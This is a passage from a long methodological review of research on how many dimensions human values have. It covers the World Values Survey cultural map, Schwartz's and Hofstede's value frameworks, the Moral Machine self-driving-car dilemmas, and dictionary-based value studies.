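Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, came to nearly the opposite view. They examined data from Schwartz's first questionnaire, given to students and teachers in 67 countries, his portrait questionnaire, given to representative samples in 19 European countries, and the World Values Survey, which covered 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that the evidence refutes strong claims that culture determines values. They also ruled out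 the possibility that differences in how people use the answer scale explained their findings.

The choice of questions may explain part of the conflict. Inglehart and Welzel's indicators include questions about God, abortion and homosexuality, on which national averages are far apart. Fischer and Schwartz compared how important people consider values in general. People everywhere largely agreed that values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence were highly important. Only the ratings of conformity followed a pattern that made them a good candidate for measuring a shared national culture.

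Values that countries agree on can't affect a country's position on the map, so the two axes can at most describe how countries differ.

The issues that divide people within a country also vary from country to country. *Endogenous Partitions* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2023) used about 200 questions from the latest wave in 81 countries to divide each country's respondents into two groups, making the answers within each group as similar as possible. In the United States, the groups differed mostly in religious belief, church attendance and moral views, and little in economic preferences. In Nigeria, they differed mainly in confidence in government and other institutions, preferences about political action, and satisfaction with the political system.

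The American division resembles the traditional axis, but the Nigerian one doesn't match either axis closely. The two countries' positions on the map don't show what divides Nigerians from one another.

However, Desmet and colleagues also found some evidence that values have few dimensions within each country. They measured disagreement within groups as the average squared distance between people's answers. Dividing a country into two groups by people's answers lowered this disagreement by 41.5% on average, compared with 1.3% when dividing it by gender and 3.0% by education. Using more than three groups reduced it little further.

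A country can show a large reduction without consisting of two camps. If people formed a single bell curve from very religious to not at all religious, splitting it at the mean would lower the variance by 64%, even though most people were near the middle. The method also uses the answers themselves to find the division that lowers the variance most. Still, a reduction of this size suggests that many answers within a country are correlated, even if the pattern differs between Nigeria and the United States.

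### One dimension, or three, or five

Welzel himself has criticised the two-dimensional map. Beugelsdijk and Welzel (2018), in *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture*, call Inglehart's concept of culture "dimensionally reductionist". They report that 20 items used for the map form two dimensions only if the researcher tells the software to extract two. Otherwise the items form one, mostly because countries with traditional values also tend to have survival values. They cite Li and Bond (2010), who favour a single factor, for this overlap.

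This seems to conflict with the ten-indicator analysis, in which the second factor had an eigenvalue of about 2.5, well above the Kaiser criterion of 1. The two analyses used different numbers of items, which may explain the difference. Rotation also makes the two factors look more equal, and the map draws both on the same scale. After rotation, the squared loadings of the five traditional indicators add up to 3.5, and the other five could raise this to at most about 4.3, given the total of 71%. But the reported share for the first factor is 46%, or 4.6 out of a total variance of 10. The percentages must therefore describe the factors before rotation, when the first accounted for almost twice as much variance as the second.

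Inglehart and Oyserman (2004) had also moved towards a single main contrast. They argued that survival versus self-expression is the same dimension as collectivism versus individualism, which other researchers had measured with different questions. If several well-known scales measure the same dimension, a list of all the published dimensions overstates the number of distinct ones.

One of those researchers, the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, had compared countries using surveys of IBM employees from around 1970. He first proposed four dimensions and later six. Beugelsdijk and Welzel analyzed his published scores on all six for 62 countries and found that two pairs merged, leaving four dimensions. Individualism and acceptance of hierarchy were opposite ends of one dimension, and a long-term outlook and indulgence were opposite ends of another.

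They then looked for Hofstede's themes in the values surveys, using data from 495,011 people in 110 countries. Of 237 questions about attitudes, they kept only the 26 whose national averages correlated at 0.5 or more, positively or negatively, with one of Hofstede's scores. They then dropped questions that too few surveys had asked, and one on which countries differed too little, which left 15. A factor analysis of 63 countries gave eigenvalues of 4.9, 3.2, 2.5 and 0.89. The drop after the third is unusually clear, and the first three factors accounted for 72% of the variance.

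The three dimensions are collectivism–individualism, duty–joy and distrust–trust. This analysis, with three factors, and the cultural map, with two, each explain slightly more than 70% of the variance. In both cases the researchers had first chosen questions related to dimensions they already had in mind, so the high percentage can't show which number of dimensions is right.

They also had to decide which factor some questions belonged to. General trust in other people loaded at 0.67 on the first factor and 0.49 on the third. They still placed it in the third, because Hofstede had linked distrust to uncertainty avoidance, and they checked that moving it did not alter their findings about change between generations. They dropped national pride, one of the map's ten indicators, because it seemed to form its own dimension.

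In *Religiosity, neutrality, fairness, skepticism, and societal tranquility*, Allison, Wang and Kaminsky (2021) analyzed every question in the sixth wave of the survey except those about people's backgrounds and surroundings and those with too many missing answers. This left 198 questions, not chosen to suit a theory, with data from 85,264 people in 56 countries. They used item response theory, which models the probability that a person chooses each answer and so can handle questions without a numerical scale. They also took account of the spread of answers within each country instead of reducing each country to an average from the start.

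Allison and colleagues found five national dimensions, which they named in their paper's title. Religiosity resembles part of Inglehart's traditional axis, but the five dimensions do not reduce to his two axes. They also write that earlier attempts to replicate the two axes had failed. Even with their broad selection of questions, the results depend on what the survey asks, since a topic covered by many questions is more likely to become a dimension than one covered by a single question.

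A year later, Kaasa and Minkov did replicate Inglehart's dimensions in *Are Different Two-Dimensional Models of Culture Just a Matter of Different Rotations?*, after taking into account criticism of his choice of questions. By rotating the axes by various angles, they could line them up with other published two-dimensional models. They conclude that no placement of the axes is right or wrong, since all these models describe the same relationships. Agner Fog also found two reproducible factors.

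Rotating the axes of a map can make it look like a different theory. If the cultural map is rotated by 45 degrees, one new axis runs from poor societies with traditional and survival values to rich societies with secular and self-expression values. The other runs from secular societies that emphasise survival to traditional societies that emphasise self-expression. Communist rule tended to push countries towards secular and survival values. According to Beugelsdijk and Welzel, a 45-degree rotation also relates two contrasts from Schwartz's work to Inglehart's axes.

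This supports the view that Inglehart and Schwartz found much the same differences between countries using separate questionnaires, but it doesn't show that two dimensions are enough. Kaasa and Minkov started from the need for a simple model and compared two-dimensional models with each other, so their comparison would not have revealed a third dimension that all of those models left out.

### Whether the answers mean the same thing everywhere

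Comparing national averages on a map requires the stricter form of measurement invariance. To test for it, researchers fit the same factor model in every country and check whether the loadings match and whether people with the same underlying value would give the same answer wherever they live.

Alemán and Woods (2016) ran such tests on the value orientations from the World Values Survey and found that the models fitted poorly and were not invariant. Boris Sokolov came to a similar conclusion about a later index that Welzel developed from the idea of self-expression values. These critics argue that if the questions don't form the same factor inside each country, researchers should not rank the countries on them.

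Welzel and Inglehart replied that a country's average answers are facts about the country. These averages can correlate with other national characteristics, such as political institutions, whether or not the answers correlate with each other among the country's citizens. They argued that requiring the same correlations inside every country would mean testing a claim about nations by looking at individuals.

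The example with pride and authority supports their argument. The country averages correlated at 0.89 while individuals' answers were uncorrelated, and nothing was wrong with the measurement. An invariance test that looks for a common factor within each country would have found none, although the pattern across countries was real.

The critics' other worry remains, which is that people in two countries may give different answers even though they value the same thing equally. The question about petitions could easily have this problem. Someone who lives under a dictatorship may say she would never sign one because she could lose her job, not because she cares little about expressing herself. Her answer still moves her country towards the survival end of the map. Similarly, "most people" in the question about trust could mean strangers to respondents in one country and neighbours to those in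 another.

Averaging removes personal quirks but not a difference that affects everyone in a country. In the example, such a difference would be part of the national component, which doesn't shrink as the survey interviews more people.

A link with democracy would not fully answer this objection either, because people may sign petitions more freely where it is safe. Countries with secure political rights would then score higher on self-expression even if their citizens' values were no different. Researchers could test this by leaving out the petition question and checking whether the link remains, or by asking people what risks they see in signing.

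Welzel and Inglehart defend the map by arguing that national patterns exist in their own right and don't have to hold among individuals. If they are right, finding two dimensions in national averages is no evidence that a person's values have only two dimensions.

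## The Moral Machine experiment

Unlike the surveys so far, which looked for dimensions in people's answers to many questions, the Moral Machine experiment used nine dimensions chosen in advance. It used dilemmas about self-driving cars to measure how much weight people give each dimension when they have to trade them off, and how those weights vary between countries. The data can't show how many moral considerations there are, because the experiment tested only those nine.

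### Forced choices between two groups

The Moral Machine is a website that a team at MIT and other universities launched in June 2016. It shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. If the car stays on course it kills one group, and if it swerves it kills another. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer, and there is no third option. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

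Each group has between one and five members, drawn from twenty characters that include children, old people, doctors, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session has 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and two test each of six attributes: species, number of lives, age, gender, fitness and social status. In an age dilemma, for example, every character on one side is paired with an older character of the same gender on the other.

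Three more attributes vary at random in all of these dilemmas: whether the car has to swerve to save a group, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. According to Awad and colleagues, this gives about 26 million possible dilemmas, not counting the completely random ones.

### The average marginal component effect

The team summarised the weight of each attribute by its average marginal component effect. For age, this is the probability that respondents spare the younger group minus the probability that they spare the older group, averaged over everything else that varies. In the following made-up example, only the crossing signal varies.

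| Younger group | Younger group spared | Older group spared |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses legally, older group illegally | 85% | 15% |
| No signal for either group | 78% | 22% |
| Crosses illegally, older group legally | 62% | 38% |
| Average | 75% | 25% |

The effect of age is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The younger group gets less support when it breaks the law, but this doesn't distort the average, because both groups break the law equally often. The real website showed dilemmas without a signal more often than the other two kinds, so the team reweighted the answers to make the three kinds count equally.

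The effect of age was 0.49. Since respondents had to save one group or the other, this means they spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. Age had one of the three largest effects, along with sparing humans over pets and sparing more lives over fewer. The smallest effect, 0.06, was for letting the car stay on course, which respondents chose about 53% of the time. Respondents also had weak preferences for pedestrians over passengers, women over men, and fit people over large people.

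The experiment can detect a consideration that everyone shares, provided the designers included it. If every respondent always spared humans over pets, the effect of species would be 1, the largest possible. A factor analysis would miss such a consideration because it relies on differences between respondents' answers.

But an average effect doesn't show how much people disagree. An effect of 0.49 could mean that everyone spares the young about three times out of four, or that three quarters of respondents always spare them and the rest never do. Awad and colleagues compared groups among the 492,921 users who had reported their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics had an effect as large as 0.1 on any of the nine preferences, and none reversed the direction of a preference. People with the same background may still differ a good deal.

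The size of each effect, and therefore the ranking of the nine attributes, also depends partly on how the designers paired the groups. If half of the age dilemmas had put people of the same age on both sides, age could not have influenced those choices, and its effect would have fallen from 0.49 to about 0.25. Awad and colleagues note that adding such dilemmas would roughly halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, and increase those of swerving, being a passenger and crossing legally.

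In another example, from the completely random dilemmas, respondents spared a lone cat only 16 percentage points less often than a lone adult, although sparing humans over pets was one of the strongest preferences overall. The other group in these dilemmas could have up to five characters, so respondents probably often did not spare the lone adult either.

### What the nine attributes leave out

Even within the experiment, people responded to more than the nine attributes. The designers had added pregnant women, doctors and criminals mostly to make the dilemmas less repetitive, and did not link them to any of the nine. Yet the four characters respondents spared most were the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman.

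The designers also left out many things that could matter in a real accident. Every outcome was certain, so respondents never had to weigh a likely injury against an unlikely death. None of the characters was the respondent's child or spouse. The team writes that even with so many answers, they could not capture the full complexity of such dilemmas. The number of effects they reported depended on how many attributes they chose to vary.

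### Three clusters of countries

To compare countries, the team calculated the nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, and grouped countries with similar results. They found three clusters:

- A Western cluster includes North America and many European countries.
- An Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- A Southern cluster includes Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

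The preferences for the young and for people of high status were weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a stronger preference for women and for fit people, and a weaker one for humans over pets. Only the preferences for pedestrians and for people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three clusters.

These are mostly differences in how much weight countries give each preference. A chart in Awad and colleagues' supplement shows that the effect for sparing the young lay between 0.3 and 0.7 in every country, so respondents usually saved the younger group even where that preference was weakest. The clustering makes the differences look larger because the team first rescaled each attribute to have the same spread across countries. A small difference in the weak preference for not swerving could then count as much as a large difference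 in the preference for the young.

The researchers also had to choose the number of clusters, because their method starts with each country in its own cluster and keeps merging the most similar clusters until only one is left. They chose three, and also used nine to compare the clusters with the nine cultural groups on the Inglehart–Welzel map. About 59% of the countries belonged to the most common cultural group in their cluster, a much better match than random groupings produced.

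The team suggests that some of the differences reflect social conditions. Respondents in individualistic countries more strongly preferred to save more lives, while those in collectivistic countries had a weaker preference for saving the young. Respondents in poorer countries and countries with a weaker rule of law were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Those in countries with greater economic inequality treated rich and poor characters less equally.

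Do the nine preferences reduce to a few dimensions across countries? Mostly not. The supplement gives all 36 correlations between them, and few are strong. The highest is 0.65, between sparing more lives and sparing the young, and the next is 0.47, between sparing the young and sparing people of high status. The average squared correlation is about 0.046, which gives a participation ratio of

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.046) ≈ 6.6.

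By comparison, the ten indicators behind the cultural map had an effective dimension of only 3.0 to 3.5 across countries.

The figure of 6.6 is probably too high because of sampling error. In a country where 100 people completed one session each, the estimated effect of age depends on about 200 age dilemmas, so its standard error is about 0.06. Random errors of this size weaken the correlations between effects across countries and make the preferences look more independent than they are. The experiment's designers also chose attributes that seemed different from one another, whereas Inglehart and Welzel selected questions whose answers were correlated.

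The respondents were not a representative sample either. They chose to visit the website, about 70% were men, and most were college-educated and in their twenties and thirties. When the team reweighted the American answers to match the population by age, gender, income and education, the strongest effects hardly changed. But reweighting can't correct for any differences between people who enjoy such a game and others of the same age and education.

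### Predicting choices from a list of weights

The average effects treat each attribute separately. Other researchers have tested whether a short list of weights is enough to predict whole decisions. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) describe each outcome by 24 features, such as how many female doctors survive and whether the pedestrians are crossing on a red light. They then translate these into 18 more abstract features. A surviving female doctor, for example, counts once as "female" and once as "doctor".

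Each respondent has a weight for each of the 18 features, and the value of an outcome is the weighted sum. If *U* is the value of swerving minus the value of staying on course, the probability that the respondent chooses to swerve is

1 / (1 + e^(−*U*)).

If the outcomes are equally good, *U* is 0 and the probability is 50%. If *U* is 2, it is 88%.

The model treats each person's weights as variations on the average weights of a group, such as a country. It also estimates how the weights correlate across people. Someone who gives babies a high weight will probably do the same for pregnant women, so a choice about one helps predict a choice about the other.

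Kim and colleagues tested the model on the first 13 decisions of each of 10,000 respondents. They drew samples of 4 to 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight decisions, and predicted the other five. They also compared the full model with simpler ones. Predictions improved when they replaced the individual characters with the abstract features, and improved further when they let people's weights differ. The full model's predictions also improved as the sample grew, but those of a version that treated respondents as unrelated to one another did not.

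The reduction from 24 features to 18 is modest, and the researchers specified the 18 themselves. Eight yes-or-no answers can't determine 18 weights, so the model learns most of the weights from other people in the group. Its success with eight decisions per person therefore doesn't mean that people have few moral considerations. If people were similar enough, the same method would work with a list ten times as long.

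### What a neural network found

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, asked which considerations such models leave out. They used about 15.2 million decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. Some of their simplest models gave each character a fixed value and added up the values on each side. Others used only two rules, which penalized swerving and crossing illegally. Combining the two approaches gave an additive model with 22 adjustable quantities.

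Agrawal and colleagues also trained a neural network, which can learn almost any pattern in the data, including combinations of features that no researcher has thought of. Where its predictions differed from the additive model's, they looked for a consideration that would explain the difference, added it to the additive model, and repeated the process. The table shows how often each model predicted the respondent's choice.

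| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two rules only | 63.0% |
| Character values only | 71.9% |
| Character values and two rules | 75.6% |
| Plus six contrasts, such as humans against animals and young against old | 76.0% |
| Plus further contrasts, such as doctors against other people | 76.4% |
| Plus combinations of two features | 76.4% |
| Plus combinations of three features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

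The additive model, with 22 numbers, was only 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the network, which has more than 3,000. None of the models could come close to 100%, because they make the same prediction for everyone who sees a given dilemma, and people disagree. Even predicting the majority's choice in each dilemma is only 80.4% accurate. That figure somewhat overstates the ceiling, because the majorities are calculated from the same answers they are used to predict. For example, the prediction for a dilemma that only one person saw is always correct.

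Despite the small gap, the additive model made some large errors. The clearest occurred when a person was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. The model's penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in value between the person and the animal. In one such dilemma, about 30% of 2,541 respondents chose to kill the person, but the model predicted that 70% would. A car that followed the predicted majority would have killed the person against most respondents' wishes.

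Agrawal and colleagues corrected this by adding a rule that favours humans over animals regardless of the signal or the lane. Adding this rule and five other contrasts raised overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Accuracy counts all decisions equally, so a requirement that matters in few dilemmas can hardly affect it, even if people feel strongly about that requirement. The last few percentage points of accuracy are therefore a poor guide to how many requirements remain.

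The simple models also predicted better than the network on small samples, and the network overtook them only as the sample grew. A researcher with a few thousand decisions might therefore have concluded that the additive model captured everything. Checking its predictions against responses to individual dilemmas would not have helped much, because the largest errors often reflect noise. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 respondents apparently chose to kill four people and save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% made the comparable choice. The network was trained on all of these dilemmas together, so the outlier had little effect on its predictions.

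### Considerations that depend on each other

Searching so many decisions can turn up chance patterns, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their findings in new experiments. They stated their predictions in advance and recruited new participants online.

Participants favoured humans over animals less strongly when the human was a criminal. When choosing between a person and a dog, they saved a criminal 11 to 28 percentage points less often than they saved a homeless man, an old man or another adult man. The difference was statistically significant in all 18 comparisons.

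The second concerned children who cross illegally. In an additive model, adding a woman to both sides of a choice between a girl and an old woman should change nothing. That was roughly true when the girl was crossing legally or there was no signal. When she was crossing illegally, people were less willing to save her side if a woman had been added to both. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child who doesn't understand the law, but not an adult. In the new experiment, three of the four differences they predicted were significant, and they found no difference in seven of the eight cases where they predicted none.

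The third finding was about choices between a man and a woman, or between a large person and an athlete, when there was no crossing signal. If the car was heading towards the woman or the athlete, participants treated that person as halfway between someone crossing legally and someone crossing illegally. If it was heading towards the man or the large person, they treated that person almost like someone crossing illegally. All eight predictions were correct. Agrawal and colleagues think participants may have used the missing signal as an excuse to save the person they already preferred.

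The finding about children shows that correct weights for age and lawfulness are not enough to satisfy people who want the car to excuse a child. Someone who considered that excuse essential would be adding a value constraint, even though it involves no new attribute. The finding about missing signals is different, since few people would defend a rule that blames large people more readily than athletes. A model can predict choices better by learning a bias, so not every pattern that improves its predictions is something people value.

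### Would people rather treat everyone equally?

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, who traces all moral judgement to harm, argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that the Moral Machine produced some of its preferences by forcing people to choose. Someone who thinks a car should ignore gender cannot say so when asked whether the car should kill men or women. If the experiment had forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians, it might have revealed a racial bias, but that would not mean people want racist cars.

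They tested this with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, asking about one attribute at a time. One group had to choose whom the car should kill, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine results. The other group could also choose to treat both sides equally. When forced to choose, 87.7% wanted to save women over men, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. About 80% wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every attribute except the number of lives.

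In a published reply, the Moral Machine team objected that the wording favoured equality. The first two options said the car would "kill" one group to save another, but the third did not mention killing. One could equally describe the third as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had run a second study, with 843 Americans, in which the third option said the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. But 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% status. 53.1% now preferred to save the people who obeyed the law.

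The team also argued that respondents could have ignored age, since every dilemma involved other attributes they could use to decide. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the method can't detect indifference, but it is less convincing as a reply to people who want the car to treat everyone equally yet still feel more sympathy for a child when made to pick a victim.

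Better evidence came from a page that users could visit after their 13 decisions, which had a slider for each attribute. Leaving a slider in the middle meant treating both sides equally. Among 585,531 users, most still favoured humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and swerving, the most common answer was equal treatment. The slider answers generally agreed with the dilemma results except on status, where respondents had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often chose equal treatment on the slider.

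These sliders started at an estimate based on the user's own decisions, which may have pulled the answers towards the experiment's results. The team found the same pattern when it looked only at people who had moved a given slider, but those people may still have stopped close to where it started. The preference for the young remains disputed, because about 80% of people chose equal treatment in one study while most slider users favoured the young. Both methods indicate that people commonly prefer equal treatment across gender, fitness and status.

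The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving took the same view in 2017, and included age. Its rules prohibit any distinction based on personal features, but give human life priority over animal life. Under this prohibition, a car would have to ignore age, gender, fitness and status, four of the nine attributes the experiment weighted. The experiment assigned no weight to the prohibition itself, though many people seem to want it.

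## How the count changes when more values are asked about

The Moral Machine's designers fixed the number of attributes in advance. The choice of questionnaire items similarly limits which factors researchers can find, because a factor can appear only if several items share some content. Psychologists have tried to make their results depend less on this choice by taking items from dictionaries, having people sort long lists of goals, and comparing one questionnaire with another.

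### Why a single question cannot become a factor

Suppose a researcher adds an item on friendship to the earlier questionnaire, which had three items on money and three on nature, and the new item is unrelated to the other six. It adds an eigenvalue of exactly 1, and the Kaiser criterion keeps only factors with eigenvalues above 1. The researcher therefore still reports two factors and treats all the variation in the friendship item as residual variance, even if respondents differ a great deal over friendship.

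If the researcher adds two more friendship items, and the three correlate with each other at 0.5, there are suddenly three factors, although the respondents are the same people as before. In general, a block of *m* items that correlate at *r* with each other and at zero with everything else has one large eigenvalue of

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

Two items are a borderline case for defining a factor. A pair that correlates at 0.5 has an eigenvalue of 1.5, but the researcher can't work out the loadings from that correlation alone, because 0.5 could be 0.71 × 0.71 or 0.5 × 1. A pair is enough only if its factor also correlates with other factors in the model. Three items have three correlations, which is just enough to determine three loadings.

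Short questionnaires often have too few items per value to test whether people distinguish the values. The World Values Survey has used an 11-item version of Schwartz's portraits, with two items for universalism and one for each of his other nine values, so researchers cannot use it to test whether people distinguish all ten. Knoppen and Saris (2009), in *Do we have to combine Values in the Schwartz' Human Values Scale?*, point out that Davidov's team could keep only four of the ten values separate even with the 21 items of the European Social Survey.

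Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, writes that there is "an almost infinite number of specific values" one could study, and gives this as a reason to look for a limited set of types. His survey had 52 items for the ten types and four for a possible eleventh, spirituality, which covers goals such as finding meaning in life. Spirituality did not emerge as a separate value across countries, so including several items about a value doesn't guarantee that they will form their own factor.

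Beauty could not form its own dimension because the survey had only one item about it, "a world of beauty", which Schwartz counted under universalism. In *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures* (2017), he replies to the complaint that he neglected aesthetic values. He had asked researchers in 20 countries to add any values they thought were missing, and none of them mentioned aesthetics. This is some evidence that he hadn't overlooked an obvious value, though the list they were checking already included "a world of beauty".

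Items can also correlate because they mean similar things. Researchers used language models to compare the wording of the items in Schwartz's 19-value questionnaire, without using anyone's answers. Similarity in wording explained 55% of the variance in how closely the values were related in people's answers. This supports the suspicion that some of the 19 factors partly reflect the questionnaire's wording.

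### Value words from the dictionary

Some psychologists take their items from the dictionary so that their choice of items doesn't depend on a theory. *From Affect to Values* explains their assumption that the more significant a characteristic is, the more likely people are to have words for it.

Aavik and Allik were the first to study values in this way. They found 560 value-related words in an Estonian dictionary, cut the list to 78, and asked 294 people how far each word named a guiding principle in their lives. A principal component analysis gave six factors: benevolence, self-enhancement, broadmindedness, hedonism, conservatism and self-realization. The factors were all correlated and loaded on a single broader dimension. They only partly matched Schwartz's values, but his two main axes were recognisable in the answers.

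Walter Renner tested 383 German nouns and 299 adjectives on 456 people in Austria. The nouns gave five factors, and the adjectives gave four that corresponded to four of the five. With two colleagues, he also found five factors in 138 Northern Sotho nouns, from a language spoken in South Africa. In the Netherlands, Boele de Raad and Jan Pieter van Oudenhoven reduced a list of 4,659 Dutch words to 641 and found eight factors in ratings by 634 people.

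A later Spanish project shows how much judgment these studies still require. The researchers started with 31,428 common Spanish words. One of them removed words unrelated to human behaviour or thought, and then those that clearly didn't describe values, including words with negative connotations. Panels of judges rated the remaining words, and 566 were left after synonyms were removed. The researchers gave these to 532 university students, about four fifths of them women.

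The first eigenvalue was 96.1 and the second 38.9. After that they fell gradually, from 16.9 for the third to 8.2 for the seventh and 6.3 for the tenth. The scree plot was consistent with anything from five to ten factors. The researchers chose seven, because they couldn't interpret some of the factors in the larger solutions and found nothing like them in earlier studies. The seven are social recognition, competence, love and happiness, benevolence, equilibrium, family and idealism. Agreement with earlier research was one of the criteria, so the similarity to earlier counts is weak evidence that seven is right.

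Other rules would have kept more than seven factors. With 566 items and 532 respondents, Caron's approximation puts the largest eigenvalue from pure noise at about 4.1. The tenth Spanish eigenvalue is well above that, so parallel analysis would probably have kept at least ten components. However, not all of the seven were stable. When the researchers randomly split the words in half and compared the factors from each half, three of the seven had similarity coefficients of only 0.67 to 0.74, where 1 would mean identical factors.

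The seven factors together explained 34.5% of the variance in the ratings. The published eigenvalues put the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension, between about 23 and 27, because the remaining eigenvalues must add up to about 351 and none can exceed 6.3. The first component accounted for nearly half of the variance that the seven factors explained. The researchers took this as a sign of a general value factor, but it could also be agreement bias. Without that component, the participation ratio would be between about 48 and 83.

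Some of this variation comes from careless answering, and some is specific to single words, so it does not show that Spanish students have 48 basic values. But the effective dimension of the ten indicators behind the Inglehart–Welzel map could not exceed ten, whatever respondents valued.

A longer list includes more values, but it makes a value with only a few words harder to detect. In the six-item questionnaire, three items that correlated at 0.5 were enough for a clear factor. Among the 566 Spanish words, it would take at least eight words correlated this strongly to exceed the noise, and about sixteen to form a factor as large as the seventh. With the 78 Estonian words and 294 respondents, four would have been enough to exceed the noise. Removing synonyms makes detection harder still, because synonyms are the words most likely to correlate.

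### Different languages, different factors

The dictionary studies found some factors that Schwartz's questionnaires miss. One is a Spanish family factor, which includes married life, parenthood, a home and a stable job, and has only low to moderate correlations with Schwartz's values. Dutch speakers had a similar factor, family and tradition. But the factors from different languages do not match one to one. Spanish benevolence, for example, includes religious words, so it correlates with Schwartz's tradition as well as his benevolence.

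To find a structure common to several languages, researchers need words that exist in all of them. *German-Dutch Comparison of Factors of Psycholexically Derived Values* started with 641 Dutch and 496 German value words, but only 168 were common to both lists. De Raad's group later compared Dutch, German and Spanish and found five components, both with 139 shared words and in a larger analysis of the words from the three languages.

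The two sets of five components were different. Schwartz points out that pleasure and virtue, two of the components from the shared words, did not reappear in the larger analysis, where no component accounted for even 30% of the variance in either. He also notes that security is almost absent from the joint results, although it is prominent in politics and matters intensely to people who feel threatened. He suspects that adding more languages would make it even harder to see what is specific to each language.

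De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues (2017), in *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values*, reply to each of Schwartz's objections and discuss how well the two approaches cover values. The two sides disagree partly about purpose. Schwartz says he meant only to show how values are arranged, not to list all value terms, and he expects any value word to have a place on his circle. He cites a study by Borg, Dobewall and Aavik that found the circle in answers to a questionnaire based on Estonian value words.

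In the same comment, Schwartz concedes that it is probably more accurate to think of values as lying on a sphere, which would look like a somewhat different circle from each angle. This could explain why researchers who use different items find different orders of values. It would also mean that the arrangement has three dimensions, of which the familiar map shows two.

### Sorting goals instead of rating them

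Wilkowski and colleagues analyzed people's ratings of English nouns that can name a goal and found four factors, which they called prominence (including status and wealth), inclusiveness (including openness to all kinds of people), negativity prevention, and tradition. The Spanish researchers could hardly have found a factor like negativity prevention, because they had removed words with negative connotations before anyone rated them.

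Chulef, Read and Walsh (2001) asked people to sort 135 goals into groups by similarity, rather than rate their importance, and a cluster analysis of the groups gave 30 kinds of goal. Talevich and colleagues (2017) collected 161 motives from a century of psychological literature and analysed judgements of how similar they were. At the broadest level they found three groups, which they called meaning, communion and agency. These divided into nine, including family, health, morality and virtue, and financial and occupational success, and the nine divided further.

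Sorting tasks measure which goals people think of as alike. People can put health and friendship in separate groups even if they would give both the highest rating. If everyone in a rating study gave both the highest rating, neither would vary, so the study would find no factor for them. The 30 goal clusters therefore don't contradict the four to eight factors in the rating studies. As with Schwartz's circle, though, the count still depends on the researcher, who chooses the goals and decides where to cut the hierarchy.

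### Rokeach's 36 values

The psychologist Milton Rokeach tried to cover all human values with a short list. He collected several hundred values from the literature, from interviews in Michigan and from words for personality traits, and reduced them to 36. Half are goals in life, such as a world at peace, and half are ways of behaving, such as being honest. Respondents rank each set of 18 by importance. Rokeach concluded in 1973 that the 36 were unlikely to be "effectively reduced to some smaller number of factors".

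Rokeach's selection of values made that result likely. According to Schwartz, he looked for values that differed as much as possible in meaning and correlated as little as possible, so his list has few of the overlapping items that produce factors. The Spanish list also had synonyms removed, but its 566 words still overlap a good deal.

Ranking also makes factors harder to interpret. The ranks from 1 to 18 always add up to 171, so moving one value up pushes others down. If the 18 values were related in no other way and had equal variances, each pair would have a correlation of −1/17, or about −0.06. The effective dimension would be 17, the largest possible for a ranking of 18 values.

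Feather and Peay in 1975 and Johnston in 1995 tried to reduce the list to underlying factors, but such attempts have not consistently succeeded. Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky did better with multidimensional scaling, which let them group the 36 values into seven or eight types. One likely reason is that the map this method produces can show groups even when the correlations between values are weak.

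Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) tried to recover all ten of Schwartz's values from the 36 items on Rokeach's list in *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*. They used a representative Dutch panel, with 6,768 respondents in 2008, who rated the items instead of ranking them. They first assigned each item to one of the ten values by meaning. They then divided the respondents into ten subsamples and checked where each item lay on the map, starting from the positions that Schwartz's theory predicts.

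The Dutch panel's answers yielded eight values. Power was not a separate value because the nearest item, "recognition, status", grouped with achievement in all ten subsamples. Tradition was not separate either, because the only item that might have fitted it, being proper, grouped with conformity every time. The answers can't show whether Dutch people distinguish power from achievement, since the list has no item on controlling people or resources.

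The evidence for even eight values is weak. Security and hedonism have only one recommended item each. The security item, "national security", did not appear in its predicted region in any of the ten subsamples, though it did in a later wave. Self-direction consists of creativity and wisdom, and its Cronbach's alpha is 0.18, which implies that the two items correlate at only about 0.1. Researchers can use the map to decide where to put these items, but it doesn't show that each of the eight values would form a factor.

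The team also left out "the family" because its meaning was ambiguous. Rokeach's item was "family security", but the Dutch translation had dropped the word "security". The dictionary study in the same country had found a factor for family and tradition, but this analysis has no factor for either. Family is missing because the item was left out, not because Dutch respondents had stopped caring about their families.

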